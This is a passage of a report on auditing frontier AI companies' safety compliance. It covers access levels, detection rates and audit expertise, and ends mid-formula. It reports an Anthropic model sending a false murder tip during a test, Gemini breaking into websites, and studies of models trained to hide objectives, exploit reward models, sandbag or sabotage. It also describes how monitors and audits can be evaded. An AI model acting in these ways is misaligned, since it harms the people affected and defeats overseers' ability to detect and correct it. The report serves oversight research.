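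Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). (Anthropic's account gives 8 October.) The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed this and several other incidents, describes the real-world impact of all of them as minimal.

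The model may not have broken any written rule. Its instructions, as ABC News reported them, prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything "destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. An auditor who compared the transcript with these instructions could have read the false murder tip and still reported no breach, unless they considered it "destructive".

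A yearly audit would probably have found the breach later than Anthropic did. An audit on a fixed date has about a 20% chance of falling within any given 72-day period, and the auditor would still have had to find the right transcript. If the tip was in one of 10,000 runs, an auditor who read 20 at random would have had a 0.2% chance of seeing it.

Outsiders did not report the problem either. The police had the tip in their records, but the model had left the name and contact fields blank, and they did not know where it came from until Anthropic told them. Axios reported that two of the organisations affected by the earlier break-ins had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. Outside complaints are a poor way to detect breaches when the people affected cannot tell that an AI system was involved. Companies could make it easier to complain by having their test agents identify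 themselves and give an address for complaints whenever they contact a real website.

Automated monitoring would have had the best chance of finding the tip quickly, if it checked for the right thing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a new classifier that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. But Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be online, so an alarm for unexpected access would probably not have gone off. A simpler method would have been to record every form a model submits to an outside website and have someone read the list each morning. Staff could then have seen the tip within about a day. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases in its October report.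 This is encouraging, but it shows only that the tools stop cases the company already knew about.

An auditor could have helped most before the test began, by comparing the list of forbidden actions with everything the model could do in a browser. The auditor might then have noticed that the list left out forms. However, a strict compliance audit does not assess whether a rule is adequate. The closest check it can include is whether somebody reviews the logs of live tests by a set deadline, and only if the company has promised to do so. If it had, this check would have exposed the slow review even if the auditor never saw the tip.

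### Detection rates in finance

Corporate fraud is one of the few kinds of wrongdoing for which researchers have estimated how much goes undetected. Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, so Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales based their estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny from everyone else, so frauds that had begun earlier were more likely to be discovered.

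The method compares how often frauds came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. Suppose, in round numbers, that investigators exposed fraud at 3% of the former clients and 1% of the others. If the two groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case among the former clients, then normal scrutiny catches one fraud in three. If the extra scrutiny missed some, the normal rate is lower. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

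The estimate holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales tested this and found no sign of a difference, but the comparison may still be unfair because Andersen collapsed in a fraud scandal. If its clients were more dishonest, the true detection rate is higher than a third.

That third includes frauds exposed by anyone, and auditors find only a small part of them. In an earlier paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the same three economists traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Auditors exposed about 10% and employees about 17%.

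External auditors do even worse in figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. For its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, members described 1,921 cases they had investigated around the world. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud had gone on for a year before anyone noticed.

The 3% is the share of detected frauds that external auditors found first, not the chance that an external auditor finds a fraud. If a colleague of the thief reported a theft in February that an auditor would have found in March, the 3% does not include it. Most of these cases were thefts by individuals, often too small to affect a large company's accounts, and external auditors look mainly for errors big enough to mislead investors. The survey includes only detected frauds, so nobody can calculate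 sensitivity from it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator for auditors of listed companies, reviews a selection of finished audits each year. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest firms was 20%. These figures probably overstate the problem across all audits, because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. A deficient audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, these deficiencies occurred in a field with detailed standards and decades of practice, which AI auditing lacks.

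None of these percentages transfers directly to frontier AI. Many breaches of a safety framework are oversights, such as a late test, and should be easier to find than fraud, which people deliberately hide. A developer's computers also record far more of its activity than a ledger does. But financial fraud often comes to light when the money runs out, and investors can profit from looking for it, whereas an undertested model used inside a company might never produce a visible loss. Finance also has agreed standards for correct accounts, which AI auditors lack for many of the promises they check.

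The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people inside a company expose more wrongdoing than its outside auditors do. But that depends on an employee having seen something. No employee seems to have watched Haiku 4.5 send its tip, and people will witness fewer breaches as AI agents do more work unsupervised.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Experts on AI risk also favour using several ways to detect breaches. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, from disrupted infrastructure to biased decisions. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that incident reporting and security information sharing would be effective, compared with 62% to 87% for outside audits before a model's release and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection.

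These are opinions about effectiveness, not measurements of it, and the ranges overlap too much to rank the measures. Respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well under competent regulators. Fewer than 8% worked in industry. The survey used "audit" to mean a judgement on whether a model is safe, so the result does not directly support compliance audits. Outside assessment of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, which got 63% to 83%, is closer to a compliance audit.

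Whistleblowers help most with breaches that an audit would catch late or that leave no record. An employee can report an omitted test score the same day, and can explain that a manager asked by phone for it to be left out. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to report inside the company and monthly updates on the company's response. Financial rewards may encourage reporting too. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law often rewards people who report fraud against the government, but 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

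Incident reports cover events that nobody thought to write a rule about, like the Philadelphia tip. But they include only what a company notices and then chooses, or is legally required, to disclose. A false tip that injured nobody would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites The Verge, Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosures in October but thought they showed the need for independent verification.

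Whistleblowers and incident reports raise the chance of catching a breach beyond what an audit achieves alone. In a hypothetical case where an audit has a 60% chance of catching it, a whistleblower 30% and an incident report 20%, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 78%. In practice the three tend to fail together, which makes the combined chance lower. An employee who is afraid to use the hotline will probably not confide in an auditor, and a monitor that misses an incident leaves the company with nothing to report.

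The larger gain comes from using tips to decide where to audit. An auditor who examines 20 deployments and recognises half of the breaches has a 40% chance of finding at least one when 5% of deployments are in breach. Suppose a tester reports that one product team regularly skips its final tests, and suppose 30% of that team's deployments are in breach. If the auditor picks all 20 from that team, the chance of finding a breach rises to 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. The auditor should still pick some deployments at random, because otherwise a team whose staff never complain would never be audited.

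## Levels of access and what each can reveal

A tip can send an auditor to the right team, but the auditor will find the breach only if the company lets them see the evidence. Auditors can use access to a model to test what it can do, and access to the company's records, staff and computing logs to check what people did. Most compliance findings depend on records and staff, although much of the research on auditing AI concerns access to models.

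### Access to the model

With black-box access, an auditor can send requests to a model and see only its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. The auditor can ask anything, as often as they like, and the method works the same way whatever is inside the model. The results reliably show how the system would behave in practice only if the auditor queries the same system that customers use and the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test, although the paper calls them "guaranteed to be faithful". Using an ordinary customer account helps with the first condition, since a company cannot easily prepare a special version for an auditor it has not identified.

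Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as how the safeguards work or samples of the training logs, and often a version of the model without its filters. If Larkfield's public chatbot refuses every question about pathogens, an outsider cannot tell whether Lark 3 lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answers, but an auditor who can switch the filter off can find out. The definitions of grey-box and black-box access overlap. Brundage and colleagues still call access "black-box" when the auditor can turn off some filters and see the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

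White-box access gives the auditor the weights and everything else inside the model. The auditor can study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of something that doesn't appear in its answers. The auditor can also train the model further, for example to remove its refusals or to bring out an ability it has not shown. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs.

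Even white-box access does not provide most of the information a compliance auditor needs. An auditor with only the weights of Lark 3 could measure how well it answers questions about biological weapons, but could not discover that staff had run the test six days late or that the board committee had signed two days after the launch.

### Access to the company

Records show dates and decisions, but the company's own staff wrote them. Staff can explain what the records leave out, though they may misremember or be afraid to talk. Computing logs show which jobs ran on which chips and when. Machines usually generate these logs, so they are a useful check on both the records and what staff say. If a report describes a week of testing and the logs show no testing jobs that week, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

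Auditors also need the resources to use their access. Brundage and colleagues list computing power for rerunning tests, technical help with the company's tools, and prompt answers to follow-up questions. An auditor who gets full access three days before the deadline may learn less than one who has partial access for three months.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which combine access to models with access to the company. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

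| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access to models** | Queries to several versions, with some filters on or off | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable | White-box access to all models | The same, plus live deployment settings |
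| **Access to the company** | Organisation chart, signed statements, some key staff | Decision records, past incidents, computing records, samples of logs and training data, interviews across teams | Any record, system or decision, and all relevant staff | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, inspections at short notice |
| **Main methods** | The auditor's own capability tests, brief attempts to break safeguards, document review | Rerunning some company tests, longer attacks on safeguards, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams, checks on chips, rewards for whistleblowers |
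| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence, selective reporting of results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion |
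| **Rough cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Ready (estimate of January 2026)** | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their sample conclusions suggest that AAL-1 involves little compliance auditing. The hypothetical AAL-1 auditor reports a capability evaluation that found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The AAL-2 auditor makes a compliance finding, having "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

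The cost estimates come "with very high uncertainty", but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and the largest developers earn far more. Companies may care more about staff time, possible launch delays and the exposure of secrets.

The estimate for AAL-1 was already safe in January because auditors had completed pilots. The AAL-2 estimate, which depended on better protection for company secrets and on standard methods, has only partly come true. Some outsiders, such as the METR team with employee-like access at Anthropic, now have access that in places goes deeper than AAL-2, but in September 2026 there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit.

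The target dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 have not yet passed, but both were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. AAL-3 by early 2027 now looks optimistic. Embedded evaluators can already watch some decisions as they happen, but AAL-3 would also require white-box access to every model and a reliable account of all major computing. The White House accord does little to speed this up, because it does not specify how deep its audits must go.

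### Error and deception

Accountants distinguish error, which is unintentional, from fraud, which is deliberate. Auditors at the first two assurance levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can find mistakes and carelessness, but they are much less likely than auditors at AAL-3 to find fraud. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

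Deception is harder to find than a lapse such as a late test, partly because the people responsible can react to the audit. Someone hiding a breach can keep the evidence out of the files the auditor will sample from, or prepare colleagues for their interviews. This is much harder under AAL-3, where the auditor can examine anything and stays for years. But Brundage and colleagues think that anyone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat should not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

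Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-4 for such readers, borrowing from the verification of arms control treaties. Auditors would arrive at short notice and even destroy samples of chips to look for tampering. They suggest that the United States and China might one day need this to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

Three breaches at Larkfield show what the line means in practice. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss such cases, so the levels here are inferred from what auditors at each level would see.

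**A safeguard switched off for one customer.** Larkfield's pharmaceutical customer uses Lark 3 without the filter. An AAL-1 auditor tests the versions Larkfield provides and reads an overview of its safeguards, so they would see no evidence of this exception. An AAL-2 auditor also reads decision records and interviews product staff, and would probably find the sales manager's written approval. If an engineer had instead switched the filter off without recording it, an AAL-2 auditor would find out only by happening to sample that customer's service. An AAL-3 auditor monitors deployments continuously and should notice that the filter isn't screening the conversations.

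**A capable model used only internally.** An AAL-1 auditor would not find the coding agent with no refusals, because that auditor sees only what the company discloses. An AAL-2 auditor should find it in computing records like those that exposed it in October, as long as Larkfield merely forgot to register it. Managers who wanted to hide it could label the job as something else. AAL-3 auditors should detect a large hidden training run, but adapting an existing model takes much less computing than training a new one. According to the table, only AAL-4 reliably covers small hidden projects. However, about forty people used this agent, and an AAL-3 auditor can interview all of them, so an audit at that level would probably find it.

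Suppose Lark 3 had scored 63% on the biological weapons test, and a manager had changed the log to 43%. An AAL-1 auditor would have no reason to doubt the lower figure. Even if the auditor's own biology test gave a worrying result, that would not prove the record was false, because different tests give different scores.

An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests. On the same 200 questions, chance would rarely move the score by more than about 10 points, so a new result near 63% would stand out. But an auditor who reruns 5 of Larkfield's 20 tests, picked at random, has only a one in four chance of picking this one.

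At AAL-3, important logs would carry a cryptographic seal, a code calculated from the record when it is made. If anyone edited the record later, the code would no longer match, so the auditor would learn of the change without having to pick the right test. But the seal doesn't show whether the record was accurate when it was made. If the manager had altered the testing software so that it wrote 43% from the start, the seal would match and only a rerun would reveal the true score.

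### Searching models for planted faults

Nobody has measured how often auditors at each level of access find breaches like Larkfield's. In related experiments, researchers have trained a fault into a model and asked auditors who did not know what it was to find it.

In the best-known experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training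 taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team had black-box access, and it may have failed for other reasons, such as less skill or bad luck.

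Black-box results also depend on how well the model hides what the auditor is looking for. Marks and colleagues used two tricks to get a model to speak in a role other than the assistant's. One revealed something relevant in 1.2% of attempts and the other in 11.4%. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model trained to resist questioning, on which the same tricks almost never worked. An auditor who finds nothing with such tricks therefore cannot rule out a hidden problem.

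**Automated auditors.** Human teams cannot play the same auditing game twice, so researchers began using AI agents as auditors. The agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents relied heavily on searching the training data and on tools for reading the model's internals. Anthropic had partly developed the agent on this game, so the rates may overstate the agent's ability.

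In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The agents could then find the root cause without seeing any training data, although the sentences sometimes contained false details. The study also found that more access can make an auditor worse. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access looked mainly in the later stages, where they expected the fault to be.

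A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had already appeared in February 2026. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring one country's interests. An automated auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. The best of 13 set-ups raised this to 58.0%. The scoring was generous, because the auditor made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right. But the auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and today's best models might do better.

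Tools for reading the models' internals helped with some of the 56 models, but auditors did best with a black-box set-up, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue. This seems to conflict with the 2025 game, where the team without deep access lost. One likely reason is that the AuditBench auditors had no training data to search. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that querying models revealed nothing unless auditors knew whom the models secretly favoured, but checking the training data turned up suspicious examples. Until tools for reading weights improve, auditors may learn more from a company's records of how it trained a model than from the model's weights.

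*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities in tests. The auditors classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still fewer than coin tosses would get on average. The opposing team had given the honest models odd but harmless habits, which real models might also have.

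Training on a single correct example was enough to bring out the full performance of the models that were hiding it. It sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, so an improvement is not reliable proof of hiding. The method could still help an auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is.

The most encouraging result comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. The team had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were lost in averages over thousands of transcripts,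 and the researcher found them by reading the worst-scoring ones. The test was easy because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

Newer AI auditors can be very good at finding simple faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave GPT-6 Astra black-box access to small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, but of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. An auditor would have to verify each report before calling it a finding.

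These models take only 25 inputs and do not behave deceptively, so the result of 69 out of 72 is weak evidence about frontier systems. A simple script found every planted flaw, which is more relevant to compliance. The researchers who wrote it knew which kinds of flaw to look for, and a compliance auditor often has the same advantage because the criterion specifies what to check.

Automated audits can also give very different scores for the same model. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents test scenarios for another and further models score the result from 1 to 10, to measure how often models cheated on impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditor a real software project for inspiration cut one model's average score from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it records of a model's behaviour in similar tests raised another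 average from 1.7 to 6.1. Neither kind of help had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours in the study. If a safety framework allowed a score of up to 3, a developer could pass or fail depending on the set-up, so a usable criterion would fix the set-up in advance.

### What these experiments leave out

The auditors in these games looked for bad behaviour in a model, whether or not any rule forbade it. Their results are therefore mainly relevant to the unsafe deployments that a compliance audit is most likely to miss, where the company follows its framework and the model is dangerous anyway. Auditors who search a model without knowing what they are looking for often fail, even when they know that researchers may have planted something.

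The games contain almost nothing else that a compliance auditor works with. They have no safety framework, deadline or missing signature, no manager eager to launch, and no tester to interview who saw the problem months ago. A real audit might do better than these games suggest, because documents and witnesses provide leads, or worse, because people can alter documents and mislead the auditor. The 58% from AuditBench is therefore not a reliable estimate of a compliance audit's sensitivity.

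None of the experiments above planted a breach in a company's records, but the same method would work for compliance. Researchers could copy the complete file of a finished release, change a date, remove an approval or swap a fingerprint, and give the file to auditors who do not know what has changed. Some auditors could get AAL-1 access and others AAL-2, to see how much the extra access adds. If the true detection rate were about 60%, measuring it to within ten percentage points would take around 92 planted breaches. That is a lot of work for one team, but feasible if several auditing firms each examined a dozen files.

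### Protecting secrets

A serious objection from companies is that deep access could create some of the dangers it is supposed to reduce. Everyone with access to a model's weights is another target for thieves, and detailed security documents would help an intruder. Companies also worry that an auditor who works for several developers could reveal one company's training methods to a competitor, even unintentionally. The law also limits access. Brundage and colleagues mention privacy rules on some datasets and export controls that may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

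The simplest way to keep sensitive files under the company's control is for auditors to work at its offices or on monitored devices that it issues. This protects secrets well, but it lets the company see what the auditors examine. A company that knows the test questions can train its next model to answer them safely. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that protect both sides, where auditors cannot take the model away and the company cannot watch or influence the tests.

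Company mergers offer another way to protect confidential information. A buyer needs to see a rival's contracts and prices before the deal, but must not be able to exploit them if the deal fails. The companies put the documents in an isolated environment, called a "clean room", where only a "clean team" may read them. Members of that team stay out of any decision where the information would create a conflict. Similarly, people who had seen one AI developer's training methods could be kept off audits of its competitors.

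Auditors can also divide the work so that nobody sees, or could leak, everything. One team might check the security of the weights while another reads the board minutes. This makes it harder to connect facts, though. At Larkfield, the missing 53% score looked much worse next to the threshold change 13 days later, and separate teams might each have thought their half unremarkable. Someone, presumably the lead auditor, has to see enough to put the findings together.

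Secure enclaves are a technical way to keep both the auditor's questions and the company's model confidential during a test. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner while the computer processes it. The auditor could run its questions on the model inside one, and each side would see only the agreed results. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Even a perfect enclave would solve only part of the problem, because it can't replace interviews with the people who do the testing.

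A newer idea is to have an AI system read documents that are too sensitive to share and give the auditor only a summary or analysis. Given the false reports in Liu and Yang's experiment, the auditor would at least need to compare a random sample of the system's output with the original documents, under one of the other arrangements.

Contracts can back up all these measures, with confidentiality agreements, liability for leaks and professional penalties for auditors who mishandle information. Developers already accept similar terms when they show sensitive material to financial auditors and penetration testers.

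The objection also applies much more strongly to white-box access and training data than to the evidence behind most of the findings at Larkfield. The auditor there could compare fingerprints on the company's own servers without copying any weights, and a thief would gain little from the date on a release checklist. So a company may have a good reason to refuse to share its weights, but that reason would not normally justify withholding approval records.

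If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it. Financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client withholds evidence. The AI company could take the dispute to an independent mediator, who would need to decide quickly. Otherwise, the company could avoid a pre-launch audit without formally refusing one, by arguing about access until the launch.

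## The expertise auditors need

An auditor with full access can still fail to recognise a breach. Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because an audit team can't audit a role it lacks. Such a team would have someone who understands each kind of work, but it would also lack any role the company lacks. Nobody at Larkfield had the job of checking that every service used the filter, so a team modelled on its staff would not include such a person either. A safer way to choose the team is to list the failures an audit might have to find and ask who would notice each one.

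### Six failures and who would notice them

A generalist can check the date of the biological weapons test and the arithmetic behind Lark 3's score of 48% (96 correct answers out of 200). Someone who builds evaluations would also read the 104 failures to see whether the test understated the model's ability. If the model refused to answer in 30 of them, it got 96 of the other 170 questions right, or 56%, which is above even the raised threshold of 55%. The model may have refused the hardest questions or the easiest, so the 56% is not exact, but it is a good reason to repeat the test on a version that doesn't refuse.

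An evaluation builder also follows research on how models behave in tests. According to Krywko, the AI lab Transluce found in August 2026 that models adapt their behaviour to the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A specialist would therefore check what information the test gave Lark 3 about the user, which a generalist would have no reason to do.

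A generalist who tried Larkfield's website would have seen the filter work, and might have dismissed the 4% of unscreened conversations as a counting error. A systems engineer would trace a request through the company's computers and look for other routes to the model, which would lead to the unfiltered bulk service. The engineer would also ask what happens when the filter crashes. Some systems hold the answer back until the filter recovers, while others send it unscreened so that customers don't have to wait. A system of the second kind could pass every test run when traffic is light, but send unscreened answers whenever the service is busy.

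**Exposed weights.** Any patient reader could have found the two entries in Larkfield's access log that lacked an approval. A security tester would look for ways to copy the weights without appearing in the log, for example from a backup or through the automated account that loads the model onto customer servers.

Two models can both score 48% on a biological risk test and differ greatly in how dangerous they are. One may know textbook facts that a beginner could look up anyway, while the other answers the practical questions on which beginners get stuck. A generalist would see only that the scores match, so a biologist with laboratory experience is needed to tell the models apart. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to draw on deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biology.

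Detecting a bypassed approval takes audit training more than machine learning expertise. A machine learning researcher might see the board committee's signature on the Lark 3 release and accept it. An auditor trained in controls would check whether the signature came before the launch, and would ask for every exception granted that year instead of the examples the company offers. Interview training also helps. Testers are likely to say yes if asked whether they followed the procedure, but a tester asked to describe the last release from start to finish may mention the score that disappeared.

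Auditors need legal expertise to spot duties that an engineer could miss. When Larkfield raised its threshold on 10 September, for example, a lawyer would think of SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing material changes. If Larkfield is large enough for that rule and the change counts as material, it had until 10 October to publish the change. A lawyer would also notice wording that could be read two ways, like the passage that OpenAI and The Midas Project disputed.

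One person may have two or three of these skills, so a team covering six kinds of failure does not need six members. The makeup of the team also depends on what the company has promised. If its framework mostly concerns cyberattacks, the team needs someone who can judge hacking skills and may not need a biologist.

### What the lead auditor does

Few organisations employ all these people. Brundage and colleagues expect that, for some years, auditing firms will hire specialists as subcontractors, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and report. A large professional services firm could lead the audit and bring in AI evaluators under "flow-down" agreements, which pass the terms of the main contract on to subcontractors. Alternatively, several firms could form a consortium.

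At Larkfield, the lead auditor would start by listing the ways staff could break each of the framework's five promises, then assign each possible failure to a named specialist. For the promise to filter every conversation, for example, the lead would ask the systems engineer whether there is any route by which a customer's request could reach Lark 3 unscreened. The specialist would answer with supporting evidence, and the lead would decide whether it amounts to a finding.

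Two specialists can both miss a problem when each assumes the other will check for it. Companies often hire penetration testers separately, and Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see those results and look for gaps. One such gap is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The penetration tester may leave the training data to the AI experts, while the AI experts assume the penetration tester will handle anything involving an intruder.

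Specialists can also disagree. Suppose the biologist concludes that Lark 3 gives beginners no useful help, but the evaluation builder thinks a fair test would have put it above the threshold. Both could be right. Larkfield's framework sets the threshold as a score, so the evaluation builder's evidence is relevant to compliance, and the biologist's opinion belongs in the report as evidence about the danger. A lead auditor doesn't need to be able to run the test, but must understand it well enough to see this distinction.

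The lead auditor cannot redo all the specialists' work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to verify the results, so the lead could have a second specialist check any finding that decides the overall conclusion. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, because research on financial audits found that requiring signatures improved results. Signing might also discourage a lead from acting as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work.

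Subcontracting also helps when experts are scarce. Someone who recently left an AI company may be too closely tied to it to lead its audit, but could still take on a narrow technical task under someone else.

### Evidence that skill changes what auditors find

No published study seems to compare skilled and unskilled auditors at a frontier developer. The best indirect evidence comes from New York's law on hiring algorithms and from factory audits.

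New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement.

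The department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same set and identified at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells help with such audits.)

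If all 17 cases on the Comptroller's list were real breaches and included the one the department had found, the department's reviewers caught about 6% of them. If only half were real, they caught about 12%. Nobody knows the true share because the department declined to investigate the list in full.

Lack of skill was only part of the cause. The department acknowledged that its technical ability was limited, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), but it made little use of an arrangement to get help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. DLA Piper adds that the reviewers did not use the department's enforcement workbook. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with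 test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

This is a fairly close parallel to frontier AI, because reviewers checked whether companies had followed rules about AI and a second team then checked the same companies. But the comparison doesn't show how much skill mattered. The second team may also have had more time or a better checklist, and it had a reason to look hard because it was searching for failings in the department's work. The material was also much simpler than a frontier developer's files. The lesson that probably still applies is that in-house expertise does not help if nobody asks for it. An audit plan should therefore specify which questions have to go to a specialist, so that generalists do not have to recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

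The factory evidence draws on far more data. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009. The factories made goods such as clothes, electronics and toys for international brands, and the auditors checked them against the brands' codes of conduct. For each item on a common list, such as locked exits or wages below the legal minimum, the auditors recorded whether there was a violation. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

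The study compared audits of the same factory by different teams, adjusting for differences such as the year and the number of auditors. The comparison would be misleading if the company had sent its best auditors to the worst factories. The company's managers said they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead, and further statistical tests found no sign of bias from the assignments.

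Better-trained teams reported more violations. Each extra course that the best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more violations per audit, or about one more for every seven courses. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to interpret national labour laws and spot manipulated payrolls. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no significant difference.

Experience helped at first and then less and less. If t is the number of years the longest-serving member of the team had worked for the auditing company, the published estimates make the expected number of violations proportional to

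e^(0.07t − 0.004t²)

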